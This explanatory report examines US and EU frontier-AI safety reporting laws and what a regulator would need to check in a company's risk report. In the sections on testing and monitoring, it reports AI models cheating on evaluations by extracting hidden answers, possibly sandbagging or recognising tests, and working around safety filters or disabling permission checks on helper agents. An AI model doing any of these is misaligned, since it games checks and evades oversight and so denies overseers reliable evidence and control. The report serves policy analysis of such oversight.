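# Can regulators check AI companies' safety reports, and can reporting replace technical safeguards?

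## What must AI companies report about safety, and to whom?

Between 2024 and 2026, the European Union, California, New York and Illinois passed laws requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier models, to report how they assess and limit severe risks. These risks include a model helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without human supervision, or escaping its developer's control.

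A government official who reads that a model's remaining risk is acceptable has to decide whether to believe it, but the company holds nearly all the evidence. The company trains and stores the model, runs most of the tests on it and keeps the test records, while the government receives a description.

Arguments about these laws often confuse several things, including technical safeguards, tests of those safeguards, and capability evaluations. Suppose a company fears that its model could help someone grow a dangerous virus, so it adds a filter to block such requests. The filter is a technical safeguard, meaning a measure that itself prevents or limits harm. Other safeguards include isolated test environments, monitoring, a working shutdown mechanism, and protection against theft of the model's weights, which are the numbers, learned in training, that determine what the model does. To test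 the filter, the company hires ten biologists to spend two weeks trying to get forbidden answers past it, and four succeed. A capability evaluation is a different kind of test, which measures what the model can do in a dangerous field such as biology or hacking.

Next the company repairs the filter and reports the test in its system card, the public report that a developer issues with a model to describe its tests, limits and safeguards. The company writes there that experts found the filter robust apart from a few weaknesses since corrected. Finally, an outsider checks the report by reading the biologists' logs, trying their four successful methods on the repaired filter, and making sure that customers are getting the same filter that the biologists attacked.

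The filter, the testing, the report and the outside check can each be poor while the others look fine. The filter might be excellent even though nobody tested it. If the biologists had two afternoons instead of two weeks to test it, even an honest report of their work would leave readers too confident in the filter. The system card might contain no false statements yet omit that four in ten testers got past the filter. A checker who has only the system card can confirm that it covers the right topics, but little else.

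The most important company documents here are safety frameworks and risk reports. A safety framework sets out how a company will assess and limit severe risks across its models. A risk report states how dangerous a particular model is and why the remaining risk is acceptable. System cards and many of the filings that companies send to regulators are risk reports.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California first tried to regulate safeguards and audits directly. In 2024 its legislature passed Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and to hire an outside auditor every year. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and then convened a group of experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which published its final report in June 2025.

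The experts' approach was "trust but verify". The state lets developers design and describe their own safety measures, since they know their models best, but does not rely on their word alone. The report recommended that companies publish their safety practices, but also that outsiders assess the risks, that developers report incidents, and that the law protect employees who raise the alarm and researchers who test models in good faith.

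Wiener's second bill, SB 53, was meant to turn these recommendations into law, but amendments weakened its provisions for verifying what companies report. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, lists the changes made as the bill's supporters tried to meet objections. The amendments removed independent audits, which were due to start in 2030, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and moved companies' assessments of the models they use internally from public documents to confidential summaries. The law that Newsom signed on 29 September 2025 kept incident reports and whistleblower protection but does not require any outside check. The committee's analysis calls the approach "very light-touch" and notes that companies must explain whether and how they deal with catastrophic risk, but that the bill sets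 no particular standards for these disclosures.

John Bailey makes a reasonable case in *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) that compulsory transparency is the right first step for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. For example, a law that fixed the design of the virus filter in 2025 might well have required the wrong filter by 2026.

SB 53 also requires a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes. If a developer promises in its framework that outside biologists will try to defeat the filter before each release, releasing a model without that test breaks the law. This requirement is weak, though, because the developer may rewrite its framework and has 30 days to publish a material change and the reasons for it.

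### What each law requires

In the United States, these duties come from the states. The Daily Herald reported that when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois act in July 2026, he complained that Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass anything similar. In *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine expects three states' laws to create a national standard in practice, because the laws are largely harmonised and developers offer the same models nationwide.

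The American duties in the table below come from the texts of three laws: California's SB 53, as reproduced in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) on AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation; the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended; and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, better known as SB 315. The European column combines the EU AI Act with its Code of Practice, a detailed set of commitments that a developer may sign to show compliance. It follows artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), except for the compute threshold and the fines, which come from Articles 51 and 101 of the AI Act. In the American columns, a "large" developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

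| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | State filing 1 January 2027; framework and audit 1 January 2028 | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026; older models have until 2 August 2027 |
| Companies covered | Developers that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model; the heavier duties fall on large developers | As in California, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | As in California | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10^25 operations |
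| Public documents | Safety framework; a transparency report with each new model, including summaries of risk assessments (large developers) | As in California | As in California, plus a summary and a redacted copy of each audit | Summaries of the framework and the Model Report, where needed to reduce risk |
| Confidential filings | Summaries of risk from internal use, normally every three months (large developers) | As in California | As in California | The full framework and, before release, a Model Report |
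| Incident deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief that an incident occurred | 72 hours from facts that support a reasonable belief | Depends on severity; 2 days where critical infrastructure is affected |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | State emergency management agency; incident reports also go to the Attorney General | AI Office of the European Commission |
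| Compulsory check | None of frameworks or risk reports; the Office reviews incident reports | None of frameworks or risk reports; the office reviews incident reports | Yearly independent audit of compliance | No yearly audit; outside evaluators get access to the model, and the Commission can demand information and access |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

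All three states set a shorter deadline for emergencies. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

The original bill for New York's RAISE Act allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, ten times the current maximums, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025 and an agreed amendment on 27 March 2026, as the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports.

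Law firms give different dates for when duties under the Illinois act begin. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* gives 1 January 2027 for the whole act, while Davis Wright Tremaine divides the duties between 2027 and 2028. The act supports the division. From January 2027, a large developer must file a statement of its names, addresses, main owners and contact persons, which includes no safety information. The framework and the audit are required a year later. The sections on incidents and whistleblowers have no starting date of their own, and the act has no general clause on when it takes effect, so the firms' date of January 2027 for these sections is an interpretation, though a likely one. The duty to publish a report with each new model also has no date. If this duty begins in 2027, companies will have to publish summaries of assessments made under a framework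 that Illinois will not require until 2028.

### What the public sees and what only the state sees

A transparency report can contain little information. For a developer below the revenue threshold, it lists a website, a means of contact, the model's release date, its languages and types of output, its intended uses and any restrictions on use. A large developer also summarizes its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and it can put all this in a system card. All three states allow developers to publish the report on the day of release, so customers may start using the model before any official has seen the report. Developers may also redact passages to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

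The laws have separate rules for internal deployment, which is a developer's use of its own model inside the company, often before public release or without one. Large developers send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from such use every three months by default. In California, a company can choose another reasonable schedule by notifying the Office of Emergency Services, while New York and Illinois require the authority's agreement. These summaries and incident reports are exempt from public-records law. The public will get anonymised incident totals once a year, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Outside researchers and journalists can try to catch errors in published system cards, but the official who receives a confidential summary may be the only outsider who reads it.

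How much reaches that official depends on the definition of a *critical safety incident*. All three states define it as one of four events: unauthorised access to a model's weights, or theft of them, that results in death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about; loss of control of a model that causes death or injury; or a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. "Catastrophic" means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

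So three of the four events require that harm has already happened. If a user gets virus instructions past the filter and the police arrest him before he has grown anything, that is not a critical safety incident under the laws as worded, and the developer need not report it as one. California's bill originally covered more, but according to the Assembly committee, amendments narrowed some categories to incidents that actually cause harm. The European Code treats near-misses more seriously in at least one respect, since a near-miss that reveals a systemic risk is a reason to reassess the safety framework.

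A more basic difference between the Code and the state laws is that the state laws make publication the default and keep a few matters confidential, whereas the Code makes reporting to the regulator the default. A company that signs the Code must finalize its framework at least two weeks before putting a model on the market and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of finalizing it. Before release, it must also submit a Model Report documenting the risks, the measures against them and any external evaluations. Signatories also commit to proceed only if they have judged the risks acceptable, and to restrict or withdraw a model if that changes. These commitments cover safeguards as well as reporting, although each company still writes, and must justify, its own criteria for acceptable risk. A developer that declines to sign can show compliance with the AI Act by other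 means.

### Who has to check, and what a false report costs

Of the three states, only Illinois requires an outside check. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. It then reports on whether the company has substantially complied with its duties, which is a narrower question than whether its AI is safe. In the invented example, an auditor could confirm that the company ran the test its framework promised without judging whether two weeks of attacks by ten biologists was enough. The state also sees less than the auditor, because the company redacts the copy it sends to the emergency agency and the Attorney General, and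 their right to request the report is subject to the same redactions.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company should have internal controls, an internal team that tests them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that oversees the other three. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't establish a common auditor or a single testing method.

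Where there is no auditor, oversight depends heavily on employees. California and Illinois protect staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers may not silence or punish them for telling the authorities about a specific and substantial danger or a breach of the law, if they have reasonable cause to believe it exists. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for such warnings. California's legislature removed contractors from these protections before passing the bill, so the biologists in the example would not be protected if the company hired them as contractors. New York's act has no whistleblower section of its own.

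The remaining protection against a bad report is the fear of getting caught. No frontier developer may make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the penalty clauses in all three states cover only large developers. A smaller company that has trained a model above the threshold must still report its incidents and tell the truth, but these acts set no fine if it doesn't. A $1 million penalty is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company the clauses cover, and a far smaller share for the leading developers. Only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties.

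The ban also exempts a company's good-faith statements if they were reasonable in the circumstances. An Attorney General who doubted the word "robust" in the system card would therefore have to find out what the company knew when it wrote the card. That means learning how long the biologists had to attack the filter, how many of them got past it, and whether anyone attacked it again after the repair, none of which is in the card.

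## What would a regulator have to check in a risk report?

Anthropic released its AI model Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. In the model's *System Card* (2026), Anthropic treats it as having "CB-1" capabilities, which concern known chemical and biological weapons, but not "CB-2" capabilities, which concern new ones. Anthropic released the model with the same biological safeguards as two earlier models, Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

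That conclusion depends on several claims. Anthropic must have considered the right harms, found out what the model can do, and placed it on the correct side of a sensible threshold. Its safeguards must hold against people who try to defeat them, and its estimate of the remaining risk must follow from the earlier claims. One false claim can invalidate the conclusion. A reviewer can check some of these claims by reading the card, but most require the raw test records, access to the model, or a chance to rerun the tests.

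Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) already presents part of its reasoning as eight numbered claims about misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developer never intended. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and the seventh is that the company has thought of enough of the ways things could go wrong. Because the claims are numbered, a reviewer can dispute one and see how much of the argument depends on it.

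### Which harms did the company consider?

Risk assessment starts with threat models, which describe who or what might cause a harm and by what steps. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic assessed chemical and biological weapons, hacking, the automation of AI research and misaligned behaviour by the model, among other things. The most likely error at this stage is an omission. A reviewer can find many omissions without more information from the company, by comparing the report's list of harms with the law, other companies' lists and past incidents.

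Incidents are especially useful because they can show that a company underrated a danger. On 1 September 2026, in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It gave as its reason the recent disclosures about how models had behaved during hacking tests. (Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model. Fable has stricter safeguards and is open to everyone, while Mythos is for vetted users.)

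A company can also name the right harm but describe the route to it too narrowly. Anthropic's reasoning about CB-2 assumes that the main limit on developing new weapons is a shortage of rare expert talent. If most weapons teams are instead stopped by months of failed laboratory work, a model that helped ordinary scientists fix their experiments could be very dangerous without replacing any great virologist. A reviewer can find this assumption in the card, but testing it takes people who know how real weapons programmes succeeded or failed. This may be one of the few points on which a government knows more than the company, since some of the evidence is probably classified.

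### What can the model do?

Showing that a model can't do something is much harder than showing that it can. A model may fail a test because the testers wrote poor prompts, withheld useful tools or gave up too soon. Getting a model to perform at its best is called elicitation, and weak elicitation makes a dangerous model look safe. Refusals cause a similar problem, since a model that refuses to answer a question about viruses may still be able to answer it. Anthropic therefore runs some of its tests on a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has no safeguards.

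Even so, companies sometimes find that they have not fully elicited a model's capabilities. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about system cards as thezvi, describes a test of whether that model could time rare harmful actions well. Anthropic judged the model "under-elicited" on this test, which made the company less confident in the result.

Mowshowitz raised a harder case in *Claude Opus 5*, his review of the card for a model released in July. Anthropic had attributed that model's weakness in biology partly to its habits of checking its own work unproductively and overcomplicating tasks. Mowshowitz objected that a competent user could correct such habits. The same objection matters for Opus 5.5, because Anthropic's case for keeping it below CB-2 is that it still has several weaknesses that the company had considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1. A weakness that a better prompt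 can remove shouldn't count as a reason to keep a model below CB-2.

To settle this, a biologist would have to read transcripts of the failed attempts and decide whether each mistake was fatal or easy to fix. Someone good at prompting would then have to try again, with better instructions and tools, on a version of the model without safeguards. The system card can describe the original set-up, but not the result of this second attempt.

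Outside testing is only as useful as the testers' time and access allow. Anthropic writes in the Opus 5.5 card that external testing agreed with its finding on AI research, which was that the model remains far from substituting for the company's scientists and engineers. One of the testers, the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026), had access to the model through Anthropic's programming interface for ten business days and tested its capabilities on five tasks. METR states that it did not mean to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies, and that Anthropic could review and edit the summary of its work before METR approved the final text. The work is evidence about the model's ability to do AI research, but a regulator shouldn't count it as an outside check of compliance, and it has no bearing on biological weapons.

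Another kind of error is contamination, which occurs when a model has seen the test questions or their answers during training, so its score partly measures memory. Anthropic first wrote in its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 that it had trained the model only on the public training questions of ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. It later corrected this because it had trained on a reshuffled mixture that also included the public test questions. It replaced a chart of scores on the public test with scores on a semi-private set that it had not used for training. No reader could have found the original mistake without access to the training data.

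A model can also find answers during the test. Anthropic corrected Claude Opus 4.6's scores on BrowseComp, a web-search test, after discovering solutions that the test's designers had not intended, according to a changelog in the model's *System Card* (2026).

If test questions appear in a model's training data, the model can look more or less dangerous than it is, depending on what the test measures. This contamination would make a model look more dangerous on a virology test, which is the safer mistake. If a company trains its model on the same harmful requests it later uses to test refusals, the model will look safer than it is. A reviewer can ask the company to search its training data for the test questions, but writing new questions and testing the model on them is more reliable.

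### What if the model recognises the test?

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to detect that it is being tested, affects nearly every result in a risk report. A model might behave well in tests and worse elsewhere, or deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous skills, which researchers call sandbagging. According to Exame's *Anthropic lança Claude Opus 5.5, com desempenho do Fable 5.1* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged signs that Opus 5.5 often suspects it is being evaluated, which makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

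Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 tried to get round its limits about 85% less often than Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1 in tests of whether it would cross the boundaries of its assigned environment. This is one of the model's best results, but it has two possible explanations. The model may respect its limits more than its predecessors did, or it may be better at noticing tests, and both are probably partly true.

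A regulator cannot rule out that a model recognised a test just by reading what it wrote while it worked, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. The Opus 4.6 card, as Mowshowitz quotes it in *Claude Opus 4.6*, reports that the model spoke less about being tested than Opus 4.5 had, but further analysis suggested that it could often distinguish tests from real use without saying so. For the same model, Anthropic drew a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests and had an AI model search them for sandbagging and refusals. That search relies on sandbagging leaving traces in the text, so it is a weaker check on a model like Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic describes as among the most capable it has tested at controlling the contents of its reasoning and completing side tasks undetected.

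Better checks require more access than a regulator has with only the card. With that access, researchers can study the model's internal activity for signs that it represents a situation as a test, compare its behaviour in tests with records of its behaviour in ordinary work, or make the tests more realistic. Anthropic says in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) that it added longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents, but that its testing still has limits.

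### How far can scoring move a result?

Even with a well-run test, someone has to decide what counts as success. In June 2026, METR (2026) published its evaluation of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. METR wanted to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the test used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

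The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR then calculated the time horizon under three rules.

| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
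|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given; beyond the range that METR considers reliable |

Every row covers the same model and the same attempts, yet the highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative for METR, so the upper end of the interval is more than five years of full-time work.

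The standard rule, which counts cheating as failure, makes sense for predicting how much honest engineering work the model could do. It is less suitable for judging how dangerous the model might be, because a model that steals the answer may also have been able to work it out, and the result doesn't show whether it could. The rule also depends on catching the cheating, since METR counted any cases it missed as successes.

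METR did not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model fell short of OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, based on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That conclusion may well be correct, but it is an expert judgement, and METR presents it as one. If OpenAI had published only "11.3 hours" in a system card, a regulator could not have seen how much the figure depended on the scoring rule. To find out, the regulator would have needed the transcripts, the scoring code and people who can recognise cheating in a transcript.

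### Has the model crossed the threshold?

Under Anthropic's definitions, a model reaches CB-1 if it can meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it can functionally replace rare expert talent. Anthropic argues that Opus 5.5 falls between the two, largely because it differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1, which the company had already placed below CB-2. So a reviewer also has to check the Mythos 5.1 card, published three weeks earlier, where Anthropic says it holds that judgement "with some uncertainty".

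Comparing a new model with an old one is sensible, and Mowshowitz, who criticises much else in these cards, accepts similar reasoning about Opus 5. But the comparison carries over any mistake in the earlier assessment. Also, if each new model is only modestly more capable than the last, several releases could together pass a threshold without any single card showing it. To prevent this, a reviewer could ask for one chart with the results of every model since the last full assessment, or choose a model at random and require the full set of tests.

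A company can also change the threshold. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, Mowshowitz describes how Anthropic changed its threshold for new weapons in version 3.3 of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The threshold had covered models that could significantly help threat actors, but now covers only those that could functionally substitute for scarce human expertise. Mowshowitz considers the new threshold strictly harder to cross and doubts that a lack of elite experts is the only barrier that matters. He also points out that Anthropic calls the change a revision in the policy but a clarification in the system card.

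After the change, Anthropic wrote in its June 2026 card for Mythos 5 that the model, without safeguards, could significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors, but judged that it had not crossed CB-2. That judgement would at least have been harder to defend under the older wording. The new wording may be justified, and a company should be able to improve a bad threshold. A reviewer can catch such changes from documents alone, by comparing dated versions of the framework and checking whether the latest model would have crossed the old threshold.

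Judgements are harder to check when they look like measurements. Anthropic reports that its internal measures show no sustained doubling in the pace of its AI development that it can attribute to AI. That finding depends on an estimate of how fast the company's researchers would have worked without AI, which nobody observed. In a report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic itself called such capability assessments "difficult and subjective". Mowshowitz complains that the tests of autonomy are saturated, meaning that models score too close to the maximum for the tests to tell them apart, and that the company's conclusion therefore rests on impressions.

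Expert judgement may still be the best evidence available. A reviewer needs to know who made the judgement, what evidence they had seen, whether colleagues disagreed, and whether anyone had written down beforehand what result would change the judgement. Interviews with staff are more useful for finding this out than access to the model.

One result in the Mythos 5.1 card shows why the advance commitment matters. In a test of running a covert influence campaign, a helpful-only version of the model scored within the range associated with one of Anthropic's thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test seemed saturated and the people being influenced were simulated. Those objections are fair, and the company deserves credit for publishing the score. But they apply equally to a low score, so the reviewer should ask whether Anthropic would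 have called that inconclusive too.

### Do customers get the model that the company tested?

Customers use a model combined with filters, instructions and rules about who may do what. A company may test a different combination from the one it sells. For example, Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent, carrying out tasks on a computer, without the additional safeguards it applies in its products. In those tests, the model refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared. This result is informative about the model and probably makes the product look worse than it is, but a regulator can't use it to judge how well the product's safeguards work.

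The difference is even greater in hacking. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic reroutes most cybersecurity tasks from Opus 5.5 to an older model, Opus 4.8. The product's safety therefore depends on which requests trigger the switch and what Opus 4.8 does with them. A reviewer would have to try disguised requests through an ordinary customer account and see which model answers. Organisations that pass Anthropic's verification programmes can get broader access, so the reviewer would need to test their accounts separately.

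A regulator may have to check whether tests of one version of a model are enough to cover another. Mowshowitz notes in *GPT 5.5* that OpenAI relied mostly on tests of its standard GPT-5.5 to cover GPT-5.5 Pro. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much more the Pro version can do, which also needs to be tested.

Safeguards also change after release. In August 2026 Anthropic decided that Fable 5's biology filters were stopping too much harmless work, and loosened them so that they blocked about 85% fewer biology requests. It continued to block riskier fields such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). This could be an improvement, since blocking honest biologists hinders their work and has no benefit. But when Anthropic writes a month later that Opus 5.5 has the same biological safeguards as Fable 5, a reviewer has to find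 out whether that means the original filters or the loosened ones, and whether anyone has tried to break the current version. The reviewer can learn this from the company's records of each version, if they link every test result to a specific model and filter setting.

### What do 300 clean trials prove?

Suppose the company in the earlier example repairs its virus filter and then attacks it 300 times without getting through once. The result supports an upper limit on how often the filter fails, but it doesn't show that the filter never fails.

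If the filter fails in a proportion *p* of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance of 300 attempts without a failure is (1 − *p*)^300. With a failure rate of 1%, this is 0.99^300, or about 5%. The chance is even lower at higher failure rates, so 300 attempts with no failures give an upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate, with 95% confidence. For any number of attempts with no failures, this upper bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of attempts.

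An upper bound of 1% on the failure rate still allows about 100 failures in 10,000 uses. The true number may be much lower, or even zero, but the test can't show that. To lower the bound to one failure in 100,000 uses, the company would need about 300,000 trials without a failure. *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Anthropic's automated audit of Opus 5.5's behaviour used roughly 2,000 scenarios. If a model behaved perfectly in 2,000 independent scenarios, the bound would be 0.15%, which allows 1,500 failures in a million uses.

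But trials are seldom independent, which usually makes the bound too low. Testers often write a few dozen requests and run each several times with small changes. If the 300 attacks consist of 30 methods tried ten times each, and all ten attempts with a method succeed or fail together, the company has effectively run only 30 trials. The bound then rises from 1% to about 9.5%.

Usually the attempts are related but not identical. Statisticians then divide the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of attempts per method and *r* measures how strongly their results are correlated, from 0 to 1. With ten attempts per method and an *r* of 0.5, the 300 trials count as about 55 independent ones, and the bound is about 5%. The reviewer can't calculate this from the total alone, and needs the result of every trial and a record of which ones used the same method, the same tester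 or the same AI model to generate the requests. Evaluation awareness can link all the trials, since a model that recognises the test environment may behave differently throughout the test than it would in real use.

A more serious problem, which more trials won't solve, is that the calculation assumes future uses will resemble the tests. Attackers look for the rare requests that work, and once one of them posts a reliable method online, the next thousand attempts may all succeed. Weeks of attempts by skilled people to break a safeguard may therefore provide better evidence than a much larger number of automated trials. Anthropic states that it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak (a very serious way round the safeguards) for Opus 5.5's hacking filters. How reassuring this is depends on who looked, for how long, and what they would have gained by finding one.

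A reviewer would also have to check small percentages from real use. Anthropic monitored Mythos 5.1 inside the company and caught it working around safety filters or broken permission checks, or starting helper agents with those checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. In a million responses, that could be almost 100 cases. The reviewer needs the number of responses behind the percentage and an estimate of how many cases the monitoring misses. One way to estimate the misses is to plant known violations in the records and count how many the monitors catch.

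### How much risk remains?

Finally, the company combines its findings into a statement such as "the risk is low". Two people can agree with that statement while their estimates of the risk differ by a factor of 100. When Anthropic moved its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", readers learned that the estimate had risen, but they couldn't tell from the words alone whether it had doubled or grown tenfold. A reviewer should therefore ask for at least a rough range of probabilities, even if the company can defend it only as a judgement.

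A risk report can also be wrong about how often its safeguards fail together. Suppose a filter misses 1% of dangerous requests and human monitors, tested separately, miss 10%. If the two fail independently, one dangerous request in 1,000 gets past both. But an attacker who disguises a question about a virus as homework may fool both for the same reason, which would bring the figure closer to one in 100. The reviewer has to find attacks that got past the first safeguard and try them on the second.

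The number of attempts matters too, because a safeguard that is good enough for 1,000 vetted scientists may be inadequate for millions of anonymous users. An estimate of remaining risk needs the company's figures on how many people use the model and how often they ask for dangerous things, and it needs updating when those figures change.

### What should a reviewer be able to answer?

The work of checking a risk report is fairly clear, whether or not regulators employ people who can do it. A reviewer who has done it properly should be able to answer the questions below.

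| Question | Skill required | Access required |
|---|---|---|
| Does the report cover the harms named in the law and the routes to harm that incidents have revealed? | Risk analysis; knowledge of weapons and hacking | The report, incident records and, for some threats, classified information |
| Did the testers get the model's best performance? | Prompting and tool-building; expertise in the dangerous field | Transcripts of failures, a version without safeguards and a rerun |
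| Had the model seen the test questions or answers? | Machine learning; test design | Searches of the training data, or a rerun with new questions |
| Did the model recognise the tests and behave differently? | Research on models' internal workings | The model's internals, its written reasoning and records of real use |
| How much would the result change under another scoring rule? | Statistics; programming | Transcripts and scoring code |
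| Would the model have crossed the previous version of the threshold? | Close reading; expertise in the dangerous field | Dated versions of the framework; past test results |
| Which findings are judgements, who made them and who disagreed? | Interviewing; expertise in the dangerous field | Staff and internal memos |
| Do customers get the model and safeguards that the company tested? | Software engineering | Version records and ordinary customer accounts |
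| How many independent trials support each failure rate, and how hard did the attackers try? | Statistics; experience of attacking safeguards | Results of each trial, attack logs and the live safeguards |
| Does the estimate of remaining risk follow from the other findings? | Risk modelling | The company's reasoning, its usage figures and tests of the safeguards in combination |

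## How complete are the reports that companies publish?

Published documents alone don't give a reviewer enough information to answer the questions above. Several groups of researchers have graded these documents and found large gaps even in the most detailed ones.

The graders all work in much the same way. They list what a good document should contain and award points for each item they find. The score measures what a company has written, not whether it kept its promises, ran its tests well or reported the results truthfully. A company with a thorough document and poor practices could therefore outscore a careful company that writes little.

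### What do companies promise in their frameworks?

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and twelve of them did. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk, graded all twelve in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They based their 65 criteria on practice in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them.

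On each criterion, a framework could score from 0%, if it didn't mention the subject, to 100%, if its treatment was exemplary. Firm promises scored higher than vague ones. The company in the earlier example would get fewer points for writing that it "may" ask biologists to attack its virus filter before a release than for writing that it "will".

Anthropic scored highest at 34%, just ahead of OpenAI at 33%. The median was 18%, and the Canadian company Cohere came last with 8%. The scores are low partly because the standard is demanding. Stelling and colleagues call it aspirational, since it comes from industries that have had decades to develop their methods.

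A fairer comparison is with what other AI companies already promise. A company that adopted its rivals' best provision on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. At least one company has made each of those promises, so it is hard to argue that they are impossible. The difference is largest in governance, where the best provisions add up to 75% and the median is 20%. Ten of the twelve companies explained reasonably well how they decide whether to release a model, but seven didn't mention internal audits. None promised to let outside evaluators report without interference, and none committed to a process for finding new kinds of risk.

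Some of these scores depend heavily on the graders' choices. Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, scored 20%. On another rating, AI Lab Watch, Google DeepMind also scored 20%, but Meta scored only 5%. SaferAI graded only the frameworks, while other ratings also cover things like safety research and system cards. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Anthropic has since replaced the version of its framework that they graded.

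In the study's example of a gap between promise and practice, xAI committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card. A company can also do more than it has written down. The scores don't measure quality either. A company gets points for setting a threshold for dangerous capabilities, even if that threshold is so high that no dangerous model would cross it in time.

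Companies have reasons to write vaguely. One is that the science changes quickly, so a test that seems essential today may be useless next year. Cohere explained that it left out risks from autonomous AI because it considered the research on them immature, and readers can at least dispute that reason. SB 53 adds another reason, because a large developer must now comply with its own framework, so every precise commitment is one it could break. But when the wording is vague, outsiders can't tell whether a company has kept its word. A regulator could reduce this problem by setting a minimum level of detail. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists the level of detail among the choices California faces in implementing the law.

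### What happens to promises when a framework changes?

By July 2026 the leading companies had published fuller frameworks, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) concluded that these had "weak teeth". The frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions. No company scored above a C+, and the evaluators found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened earlier commitments, according to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026).

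*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traces each commitment from the old version to the new one in twelve pairs of successive frameworks from seven companies. It then examines whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or an announcement, would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction.

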